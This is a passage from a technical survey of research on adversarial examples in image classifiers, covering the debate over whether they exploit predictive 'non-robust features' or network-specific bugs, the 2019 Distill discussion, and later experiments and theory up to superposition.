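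Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on a version of D_det made with a ResNet-50. An architecture that does well on natural images after this training must be able to learn the features that the ResNet-50 uses. They then measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of the same five architectures. The architectures that had learned more from D_det were also easier to fool. The pattern was the same when they counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the attacker's target label.

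The result comes from only five architectures and one source network, and an architecture's similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both its test accuracy and its transfer rate without one causing the other. But neither the linearity hypothesis nor the concentration theorems predict that a network can learn to recognise natural images from another network's adversarial examples, let alone that architectures that learn better this way are also fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples.

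### A Gaussian model of vulnerability

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a task in which they could describe the non-robust features exactly, building on an earlier model by Tsipras and colleagues. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution. The two distributions have the same covariance matrix Σ, and their means are μ and −μ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, then labels an input x by the sign of

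$$x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The factor Σ⁻¹ means that the learner uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. A small step in a direction where the data hardly vary therefore counts as a large distance. The attacker's budget uses the L2 norm, which treats all directions alike. This mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable.

For example, take two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and class means of ±1 and ±0.1. Each coordinate's means are one standard deviation from zero, so the two coordinates are equally informative. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. An attacker starting from a class mean has to move the input by 2 along the first coordinate to reach the decision boundary, but by only 0.2 along the second, so the second coordinate is the non-robust feature.

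The paper's first theorem concerns an attacker who pays a penalty of strength C for the size of the perturbation. In d dimensions, the attack raises the average loss in proportion to

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d$$

where I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, the expression is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, so that the two measures of distance agree. With C = 20 and two directions of variance 1, it equals 0.22. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, it rises to 3.05.

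The loss in this theorem measures how unlikely an input is under its own class's distribution, not whether the input is misclassified. An attacker can raise this loss by pushing the input away from its class mean in any direction, even directly away from the other class. The theorem therefore shows how much an attacker can worsen the model's fit, but whether the attack produces a wrong label depends on the classifier's weights, as in the two-coordinate example.

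A second theorem describes adversarial training. The learner still finds the correct μ, but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where λ shrinks as the budget grows. The added multiple of I matters most in the directions where the data vary least, so the learner trusts those directions less. In the example, a budget of about 0.06 corresponds to λ = 100. The weight on the second coordinate falls from 10 to 3.8, while the weight on the first hardly changes. The distance from a class mean to the boundary grows from 0.20 to 0.35, but accuracy on unmodified inputs falls from 92.1% to 90.2%, because the classifier makes less use of an informative coordinate.

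Adversarial training also turns the gradient towards the line that joins the two class means. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 79 to 70 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this result and offer it as a reason people find the gradients of adversarially trained networks easier to interpret.

The geometry closely resembles boundary tilting, except that Tanay and Griffin assumed the low-variance direction is irrelevant to the class. In the Gaussian model the direction is informative, and the tilted boundary is the most accurate one possible. The mathematics cannot establish which case applies to photographs, but D_det is evidence that at least some of the directions attackers use are informative.

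### From mislabelled images to "features"

In the D_det experiment, a network trained on slightly perturbed, wrongly labelled images classified 43.7% of natural test images correctly. Learning from the visible content of the training images would lead the network to the wrong class, so the useful information must come from the perturbations.

To count as a useful, non-robust feature, what the new network learned must predict the labels of natural images, and a small perturbation must be able to reverse it. The test accuracy shows that it is predictive. It is also reversible, because the perturbations used to construct D_det, with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, made it agree with the target label instead of the original one. This part of the argument is strong for CIFAR-10 and these networks.

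The claim that the features come from the data, and not from the network under attack, needs further argument. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a second network only on unaltered images that a first network had misclassified, using the first network's wrong answers as labels. The second network reached 49.7% accuracy. He concluded that in experiments of this kind, the second network picks up what the first has learned. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is compatible with their claim, because the first network can pass on something useful only if it has learned features that work on natural images. It is less clear what those features respond to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that they respond to small patterns that are typically entangled with the larger ones people recognise.

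The claim also requires that the predictive part of a perturbation is the part that fools the network, and D_det does not test this. A perturbation could contain a faint predictive pattern that a new network can learn from, along with a stronger component that exploits a quirk of the first network and causes most of its errors. The transfer results make this less likely for adversarial examples that fool several networks, since a quirk of one network should not affect the others, but they provide little evidence about examples that fool only one.

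A conclusion about adversarial examples in general also requires assuming that those found by PGD are typical. Nakkiran constructed others that fool one network but almost never transfer, and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about natural images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. Despite their paper's title, they claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, which will remain after researchers fix the others unless training discourages networks from using these features.

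## The 2019 Distill discussion: objections and replies

On 6 August 2019, three months after Ilyas and colleagues released their paper, the online machine-learning journal Distill published six comments on it, each with a reply from Ilyas and five co-authors. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the organisers, Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, approached some researchers who were already trying to make sense of the results and others who were experts in the subject. Several commenters ran new experiments, some spending weeks on them.

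Replication was a particular concern because researchers who report a robust network have tested it with their own attacks, and can easily mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first. Each wrote his own code for the D_det experiment, in which a network learns from adversarial examples that carry the wrong label, and found the same effect. Goh also reproduced the D_rand version. Nakkiran trained networks on the D_R images that the original team had released, and the networks appeared robust, although this did not test how the team had made the images. No replication attempt failed, so the argument was mostly about what the results meant.

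### The two worlds

The original team described the dispute as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit directions that carry no information about the class of a natural image. In World 2, they reverse features that do help a network classify natural images. Engstrom and colleagues point out in their replies that World 1 would be better news, because robustness might then come from fixing models, for instance by reducing overfitting. In World 2, a network can still be vulnerable even if it has learned only features that are truly predictive in its data.

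A small example shows why they thought the D_det experiment could distinguish the two. Suppose a network scores images by r + 20q and answers "cat" when the score is positive. The feature r is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while q is zero on every natural image. Lowering q by 0.1 turns a cat's score from 1 to −1, and raising it by 0.1 turns a dog's score from −1 to 1. A new network is then trained on the altered cats labeled "dog" and the altered dogs labeled "cat". It can learn that a negative q means "dog", which is useless on natural images, or that r = 1 means "dog", which is wrong. Neither rule would let it classify natural images better than chance, but the networks trained on D_det did much better than that.

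Engstrom and colleagues count overfitting, concentration of measure and high dimensionality as "bugs" that belong to World 1. These causes have little in common. Overfitting is a fault of one trained network that better training may fix. Where a concentration theorem applies, every classifier that makes some errors is vulnerable, and better training helps only by making errors extremely rare. Nakkiran later built examples that are bugs in a narrower sense, flaws of one network that reflect no predictive pattern in the data.

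### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran accepted that standard attacks find features, but he suspected this was because of how the attacks work. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and this direction may include real signs of that class. For example, to get a picture of a dog classified as a plane, PGD may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

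To avoid such signs, he trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights, and changed what the attack minimises:

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

Here f is the network under attack, x′ the altered image, t the target class, y the correct class and f₁ to f₁₀ the additional networks. The first term pushes f towards predicting t, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting y. A bluer background would push all eleven networks towards "plane", so the second term discourages it, leaving changes that should fool only f.

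He tested the altered images on a freshly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. He then repeated the D_det experiment with both attacks, shifting every image towards the next class in the list and giving it that class's label. The last two columns of the table show how the networks trained on these images labelled natural test images.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Correct label after training | Next label after training |
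|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fools its target almost as often as PGD but rarely transfers to a new network. An ordinary network with 5% test error gives any particular wrong label to roughly 0.6% of natural images, so the attack's 0.8% transfer rate is close to what unmodified images would produce. But Nakkiran counted a transfer only when the new network gave the attacker's chosen label, so the figures leave out any other mistakes the images may have caused.

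Training on these images teaches the network almost nothing about the real classes. Its accuracy of 2.5% is below the 10% expected from guessing because it has learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, for instance calling dogs "frogs". A network trained on unaltered images with shifted labels should give the next label about 95% of the time, but this one does so only 75.9% of the time. The most likely reason is that it also came to rely on something in the perturbations that doesn't help on natural images, much as it would in World 1.

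The added term keeps ten networks predicting the correct class, so it may also add faint patterns typical of that class. These would then appear in training under the wrong label and lower the accuracy further. The effect is probably small while the ten networks are confident, because their loss is then nearly flat, but it means that 2.5% is not a clean measure of a perturbation without any features. Nakkiran also tried subtracting the ten networks' average gradient towards the target class. This worked well for small budgets, but the version in the table was easier to optimise for larger ones.

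He allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 2.5 in the L2 norm, five times the L2 limit that Ilyas and colleagues used. Within those limits, nearly every image has an adversarial example that appears to exploit a quirk of one network. He concluded that bugs are abundant and that the two worlds can coexist, since the same network has adversarial examples of both sorts.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that Nakkiran's adversarial examples were bugs, but replied that their thesis requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argued that his result supports their account of transfer. In the original paper, the architectures that learned most from D_det were also the easiest to fool with examples transferred from the source network. Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, since they transfer poorly and networks learn little from them. In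 one respect this is better evidence than the comparison of five architectures, because Nakkiran deliberately reduced transfer and learning also fell. But if the extra term adds patterns of the correct class, it would by itself lower both transfer and learning.

Ilyas et al. also replied to the idea that PGD perturbations exploit bugs and contain features only as a faint by-product. If that were so, a network trained on D_det should rely mostly on the visible content and predict the next label, but theirs predicted the correct label more often. Nakkiran's replication supports this result for L2 attacks but not for L-infinity attacks, so how strongly networks rely on the perturbations depends on details of the attack and training.

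Nakkiran also pointed out that the original experiment implies a way to sabotage training data. An attacker could shift every training image imperceptibly towards the next class but leave its correct label in place. In CIFAR-10, the class after cat is deer, so an image labelled "cat" would carry a faint deer pattern, and the network would learn to associate that pattern with "cat". By the symmetry of the labels, the 43.7% figure for D_det becomes the share of natural images that the network would assign to the previous class, for example by labelling dogs as deer and cats as birds. Someone checking the training set would find no mislabelled images. Nakkiran derived this result from the published figure without running the attack.

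### Vulnerability without non-robust features

When a network is trained on photographs, non-robust features in the photographs may have helped produce its bugs. To rule this out, Nakkiran made a dataset that he argued had no non-robust features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every value. One label in ten is wrong.

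A classifier that averages the pixels and checks the sign correctly identifies every image's colour, even if an attacker can change every value by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was enough to flip the trained network's prediction on almost every test image.

The wrong labels and the pixel noise together make the network vulnerable to adversarial examples. A white image labelled "black" differs from other white images only in its noise, so to fit the label the network must change its output sharply in response to tiny differences. It has not yet learned to do this early in training, so stopping after one pass through the data gives a robust network. Tanay and Griffin had already proposed overfitting as a cause of adversarial examples in 2016.

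The squares experiment shows that overfitting can produce adversarial examples even when the data contain no fragile pattern for the network to learn. It does not show how much overfitting contributes to the vulnerability of an ordinary photograph classifier, because a tenth of the squares' labels are deliberately wrong and the correct rule is trivial. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and also cited it as support for their own view, because the same network does not become vulnerable when trained on squares without label noise or overfitting. They argue that in both cases the data help determine whether ordinary training produces a vulnerable network.

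### Trouble with the definition

The original definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Nakkiran called it vacuous, objecting that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs elsewhere. He therefore had to set this definition aside to say that the squares have no non-robust features.

The squares provide a simple example. Let one feature be the sign of the average pixel. Let a second feature give the same answer when every pixel is within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and the opposite answer otherwise. The two features agree on every image in the dataset. But among an image's 3,072 noisy values, at least one is almost always within 0.001 of the 0.1 limit, so an attacker can reverse the second feature's answer by pushing that value past the limit, a change of about 0.001. The definition therefore counts the second feature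 as useful and non-robust, although the only pattern in the data is the colour of the square.

Whether a dataset has non-robust features then depends on which functions one considers, and the definition does not limit them. Nakkiran offered no replacement definition. His statement that the squares lack such features "for any reasonable intrinsic definition" is persuasive for data this simple, but it relies on intuition, which nobody could apply to photographs in the same way.

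Goh made a similar criticism using linear features. He split CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs into their principal patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine texture. The fine patterns were less robust than the broad ones and less useful for telling trucks from frogs. No single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile, so he combined patterns into features that were both.

One way is to add up many fragile patterns that each predict the label weakly. If a hundred of them each have a correlation of 0.05 with the label and vary independently within each class, their sum has a correlation of about 0.45. Goh considers this the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. An attacker who reverses the sum removes information about the class.

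The other way is contamination. For example, a robust feature might have a correlation of 0.5 with the label and an unrelated, fragile feature a correlation of zero, both with a variance of 1. Adding them and dividing by √2 gives a mixture with a correlation of 0.35. If an attacker can shift the fragile part by one standard deviation, the correlation falls to −0.35, so the mixture counts as a useful, non-robust feature under the definition. By any ordinary standard it is a bug, because everything useful in it is robust and a network could drop the fragile part without losing accuracy.

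Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows contaminated features but replied that such features cannot explain their experiment's result. If the attack used to build D_det had changed only the useless part of a contaminated feature, the useful part would still have indicated the original class, and the new network would have learned to associate it with the wrong label. The network would then have failed on natural images, which it did not. The reply is convincing, and it means the experiment supports a more specific claim than the definition states. Both sides left open the problem of finding a definition that separates Goh's two cases.

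### Whether robust features leak into the perturbations

Goh's other comment concerned the possibility that a network trained on D_rand learns from robust features that the attack has slightly strengthened.

To measure how much a classifier could learn from robust features, Goh needed features whose robustness he could prove. He adversarially trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as the features. Because the scores are linear, he could calculate exactly how far an attacker could move them. He required at least 80% of the classifier's test predictions to stay the same under any change with an L2 norm of up to 0.25. Using only these scores, he then trained one new linear classifier on D_rand and another on D_det, and tested both on natural images.

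After training on D_rand, it reached 23.5%, which Goh compares with a total of 88%. But Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for D_rand on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, so Goh appears to have taken the 88% from the wrong column. His comparison for D_det is sound, because his 44% matches their 43.7% on CIFAR-10 after rounding.

| Training set | Accuracy from ten robust features | Total given by Goh | CIFAR-10 total in the original paper |
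|---|---|---|---|
| D_rand | 23.5% | 88% | 63.3% |
| D_det | 6.81% | 44% | 43.7% |

The correction makes the leak in D_rand look larger. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so robust features can account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. Goh's own total would suggest about a sixth. He describes 23.5% as a weak lower bound because nonlinear robust features might give higher accuracy. But the bound applies to the accuracy that robust features make possible, and a deep network trained on D_rand may not have used them.

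For D_det the result is below chance, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh found no leakage there and concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed D_det partly to rule out such leakage.

### Learning from other wrong labels

Wallace questioned whether adversarial perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it a test accuracy of 63.1%. It misclassified 18,768 of the 50,000 training images. A new network trained on those images, unaltered but labeled with the first network's wrong answers, reached 49.7% test accuracy.

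In another version of the experiment, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might be labelled "8". He then trained a second network on only the clothing pictures and these labels. Although its training data contained no digits, the second network correctly classified 91.04% of MNIST test digits, or 94.5% when he first adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match MNIST.

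He interprets all of this as distillation, so D_det would be another case of information about a trained network getting into a dataset. His smallest example shows why this might trouble the feature account. He scattered 32 points at random on a plane, gave them random labels and trained a small network to memorise them. He then trained a second network only on the first one's adversarial examples, and it gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Random labels have no predictive features behind them, so the second network recovered what the first had memorised. However, guessing would be expected to get 16 right, so 23 is only modestly better for a single run, and the test used the points the first network had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues tested on new photographs, where memorising the training set is little help.

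The experiments also differ in how the second network learns about the first. In Wallace's experiments with CIFAR-10 and clothing, the labels come from the first network, so they contain information about what it responds to. In D_det, the labels follow a fixed rule, so the second network can learn about the first only through the altered pixels. Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but in D_det the perturbations are necessary.

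Engstrom and colleagues accepted the word "distillation". They argued that the copying cannot work by reproducing the first network's weights, because it succeeds across architectures, so the second network must be learning useful features from the first. They interpreted Wallace's mislabelled photographs in the same way. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, the next network learns from that label that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

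They also considered whether training on any large enough set of inputs, labelled by the first network, would reproduce that network's behaviour, whatever the inputs contain. This holds for linear models, which a few points can determine, but it need not hold for deep networks, which are far more flexible. Nakkiran's images are a counterexample, because they also carry the labels that the attacked network gives them, yet training on them does not recover that network's behaviour on natural images. The content of the perturbation therefore matters, and "distillation" alone does not predict when training will copy a network's behaviour.

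### Superficial correlations

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer did not dispute the thesis but thought it was a special case of a familiar idea. Researchers who study how models cope with changed conditions already held that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Hendrycks and Gilmer cited networks trained on ImageNet photographs with everything but the finest detail filtered out. The filtered pictures look plain grey to a person, but the networks classified half of them correctly.

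They therefore criticized the whole field for treating resistance to small perturbations as robustness, when it is only a narrow kind. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more sensitive to broad patterns, so it may replace one superficial correlation with another. In one test, it cut accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. They urged researchers to test against a much wider range of changes.

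Engstrom and colleagues agreed about the wider range and welcomed the grey pictures as another example of networks learning from what people cannot see. But they disagreed about how familiar their thesis was. They replied that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have, and that few had seen it as the result of relying on useful features. The fog result also illustrates that "robust feature" always means robust to a stated set of changes. For example, a broad pattern of light and dark may survive every perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 but disappear in fog.

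In the sixth comment, *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) found that style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, worked far better with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one.

### What the two sides agreed on

Engstrom and colleagues clarified that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they result purely from the dataset. Data may contain a predictive but fragile pattern that only some architectures can learn, in which case the architecture is also part of the cause. They promised to make both clarifications explicit in the paper.

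Readers had reason to think otherwise, because the title says adversarial examples are not bugs and the paper calls vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". Its discussion of D_R also describes vulnerability as a property of the dataset. In its replies, the original team claims only that adversarial examples can arise from useful features, and that those found by standard methods do. Nakkiran and Goh both accept this for examples found with PGD, and the original team accepts that Nakkiran's modified attack finds bugs in the same kind of network. A more accurate title would have said that some adversarial examples are features.

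Even the weaker claim implies that eliminating overfitting would not make a network robust as long as it uses fragile patterns that predict the label. Removing those patterns from the data would not be enough either, since the network trained on black and white squares had none to learn and a change of 0.01 still fooled it. Nobody in the discussion measured how much of an ordinary PGD perturbation's effect comes from predictive patterns and how much from quirks of the network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* took up that distinction again in 2026.

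## Tests of the feature account since 2019, and the superposition hypothesis

The 2019 discussion left open where non-robust features come from. If they are patterns in natural images, any method that learns well from those images should be able to find them. If they arise by chance in one network, retraining it from new random weights should change them. They might also depend on the training method, since a network trained to name the object in a photograph may rely on different patterns from one trained to fill in missing parts of the photograph.

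### Non-robust features under other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the last possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They rebuilt two CIFAR-10 training sets that Ilyas and colleagues had made, D_R from an adversarially trained network and D_NR from a normally trained one. They then trained new networks on each set with four methods. One was ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, and the other three were self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of an image alike, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. Finally, they trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and tested it on natural images.

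They divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for D_R and 0.307 for D_NR. They concluded from this that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to supervised learning.

The comparison is biased towards D_R, though. The procedure could change the images in D_R without limit, so they visibly resemble the class on their label. It could change the images in D_NR by an L2 distance of only 0.5, so each still looks like an unrelated photograph with a faint pattern on top. Training without labels does little to make a network learn that pattern, so the low ratio may only mean that self-supervised training misses faint patterns, even ones that predict the class well.

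A second experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues adjusted images of random noise until a self-supervised network responded to each as it would to a chosen photograph. They then trained new networks on the adjusted images with all four methods. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on natural images, where guessing would give 10%.

| Network used to adjust the noise | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
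|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each method learned most from noise adjusted for its own kind of network. The first row is the most informative because supervised training can in principle use any pattern that predicts the labels, yet it got little from patterns that gave contrastive learning 60.02%. The second row is much less clear because contrastive learning did almost as well as masked image modelling.

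Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks of the same architecture. Some of that gap comes from how the attacks work. A classifier with 78.51% accuracy on unmodified images was still 70.31% accurate when the attack used the full contrastive objective, which includes random crops, colour changes and an extra set of layers. Its accuracy fell to 59.76% without those additions, and to 33.20% when the attack pushed the network's representation away from that of the original image. An attack on the ordinary classification loss reduced accuracy to 0.78%. The training method clearly matters, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the methods differ only in degree.

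### Why a network can learn from perturbations

The strangest result of 2019 was that a network can learn to classify natural images from mislabelled adversarial ones. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that this should happen in a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1, and its training images are nearly at right angles to one another. After long training, its decision boundary depends only on a weighted sum of those images:

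$$w=\sum_k \lambda_k\,y_k\,x_k$$

Here x_k is a training image, y_k its label and λ_k a positive weight. An attacker who wants the label t adds εt·w/‖w‖ to an image. Every perturbation is therefore a faint overlay of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted.

A very simple learner shows why this is enough to learn from. Suppose it multiplies each altered image by its assigned label t_n and averages the results. Since t_n² is always 1, it gets

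$$\frac1N\sum_n t_n\Big(x_n+\varepsilon t_n\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big)=\frac1N\sum_n t_n x_n+\varepsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

If the assigned labels are random, the visible images in the first term mostly cancel, while the perturbations in the second all add up. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 once the average colour is subtracted. With 50,000 images, the first term has a typical length of 14/√50,000, or about 0.06, while the second has a length of 0.5 at the budget Ilyas and colleagues used. The learner therefore ends up with a rule close to w, the first network's rule. Kumano and colleagues show that a trained network's boundary has the same two parts.

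The cancellation needs random labels, as in D_rand. In D_det, the visible content consistently points to the wrong class, so the first term does not cancel. For the case where every label is swapped, the theory also assumes that ordinary networks rely mainly on non-robust features, which is part of what the feature account is supposed to establish. The theory is therefore strongest for D_rand, which provides weaker evidence than D_det.

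It also requires the budget to shrink as the training set grows, to sizes far below those of real attacks. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, drops this limit and the condition on the images. It assumes instead that the hidden layer is so wide that training barely changes its weights. The required width grows with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that square is 9.4 million, before other factors are included. In a test with 100 dimensions, however, about 100 units were enough. A perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the dimension rises. The training images most similar to the attacked one contribute most to the sum.

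Their experiments with real networks go further than the proofs. On CIFAR-10, training on L2 perturbations gave 77.1% accuracy with random target labels and 42.8% with the next label in the list. Perturbations confined to a few pixels gave 54.9% and 16.8%. When the team added L2 perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, the new network reached 27.9% on MNIST but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing.

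Kumano and colleagues present all this as support for the claim that perturbations contain class features, but their own test on artificial data suggests a more cautious reading. They trained the first network on random noise with random labels, so there was no class pattern to find. A second network, trained on 10,000 other noise images perturbed to fool the first, still gave 99% of the original training points their original labels. The perturbations had carried over what the first network had memorised. Wallace had seen a much weaker version of this effect in 2019 with 32 random points. The theory thus explains how a perturbation can carry information about the first network's training data, whether or not that information is useful on new images. For photographs, the evidence that some of it is useful is still the accuracy on new test images.

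### Measuring the share of bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers a way to estimate how many adversarial examples exploit a flaw of one network. The idea is that networks trained from different random weights tend to learn the same predictive patterns but have different flaws. The team trained four extra copies of the network under attack and averaged their output probabilities, written f̃. For each adversarial example they computed

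$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

The numerator uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much the copies' output probabilities differ between the original image and the altered one. The denominator ρ is the average distance between two natural images from the same pair of classes. A score of 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly change, so the example is probably a bug.

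The table covers successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

| Training | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Examples scoring below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
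| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 27.8% |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 16.2% |
| SAM | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
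| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

With a cut-off of 0.10, most successful attacks on the ordinary network look like bugs at the smallest budget, 1/255, but almost none do at the usual 8/255. Few attacks succeed at 1/255, however. As a share of all test images, apparent bugs rise from about a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255 before they fall.

The fall shows that PGD more often finds changes that affect all the copies as the budget grows. Bugs still exist at larger budgets, since any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Nakkiran's modified attack found them for nearly every image at 8/255.

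Some perturbations with low scores may not be bugs. A perturbation might add just enough of a predictive pattern to push one network across its decision boundary, but slightly too little to push the copies across theirs, and it would then get a low score. The 2013 experiments suggest that this happens, because minimal changes made against one MNIST network fooled a second far more often once Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them. If those changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, enlarging them should not have helped so much. The measure would also wrongly count a flaw that all the copies share as a feature. The paper describes bugs and feature-based examples as the ends of a continuous range, and warns that the measure may fail where training runs differ a lot.

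Two further tests support the distinction. In the first, the team took adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with a version of Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to their original label. A predictive pattern should survive these changes because training encouraged the network to recognise it despite them. But the ordinary PGD examples may also have kept the attacker's label because 16/255, twice the usual budget, lets the attack push an image so far into the target class that small changes cannot bring it back.

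Nakkiran's attack may add faint patterns of the correct class, which would mislead a network trained on D_det. The second test therefore uses random target labels, which are almost unrelated to those patterns, so the patterns could do little harm. A network trained on this set still reached only 11.3% accuracy on natural images, compared with 62.0% for a network trained on ordinary PGD examples. So these perturbations seem to contain almost nothing that helps classify natural images.

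SAM reduced the share of apparent bugs but did not make the predictive patterns harder to manipulate. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it cut the share of apparent bugs at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%. To measure how easily the predictive patterns could be manipulated, the team took attack directions from the copies and found the smallest change along them that fooled the network itself. The average L2 length of this change was 0.38 for both ordinary and SAM-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. This is the best evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, because SAM reduced only the first.

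### Non-robust features in "robust" training sets

D_R was meant to contain only robust features. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and called their robustness false. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. At the L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.93%, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported with PGD. In the L-infinity norm at 4/255, it was 12.37%. The result also depends on how the networks are trained. In a separate comparison, leaving out random flips and crops cut the L2 figure from 19.49% to 8.24%. Self-supervised training left almost no robustness, with accuracy as low as 0.23%.

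Li and colleagues took the gap between these networks and adversarially trained ones as a sign that robust data cannot fix every weakness of a model. If so, the remaining adversarial examples should mostly be bugs, but *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that most are not. At 8/255, a network trained on D_R had an accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one, but only 9.6% of the D_R network's adversarial examples scored below 0.10. The team concluded that non-robust features had come back. When they used this network to build a new "robust" set by the same procedure, the images looked more like those of D_NR than those of D_R.

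Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones. A broad pattern such as a dog's outline may contain many small cues that also predict "dog", and a network trained in the ordinary way on pictures of the outline can learn those cues, so the dataset alone does not determine which features a network learns. The evidence is weakened because the four copies presumably learned from D_R too, so an artefact of how the set was made could affect all of them and be counted as a feature.

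### Superposition

All these experiments examine only the images a network receives and the labels it outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, "feature" instead means a direction in a layer's activations. How far the activations extend along that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present.

A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions that are all at right angles to one another. It can represent more than 20 features if some of their directions are not at right angles, which is called superposition. This works well when features are sparse, meaning that each input contains only a few of them.

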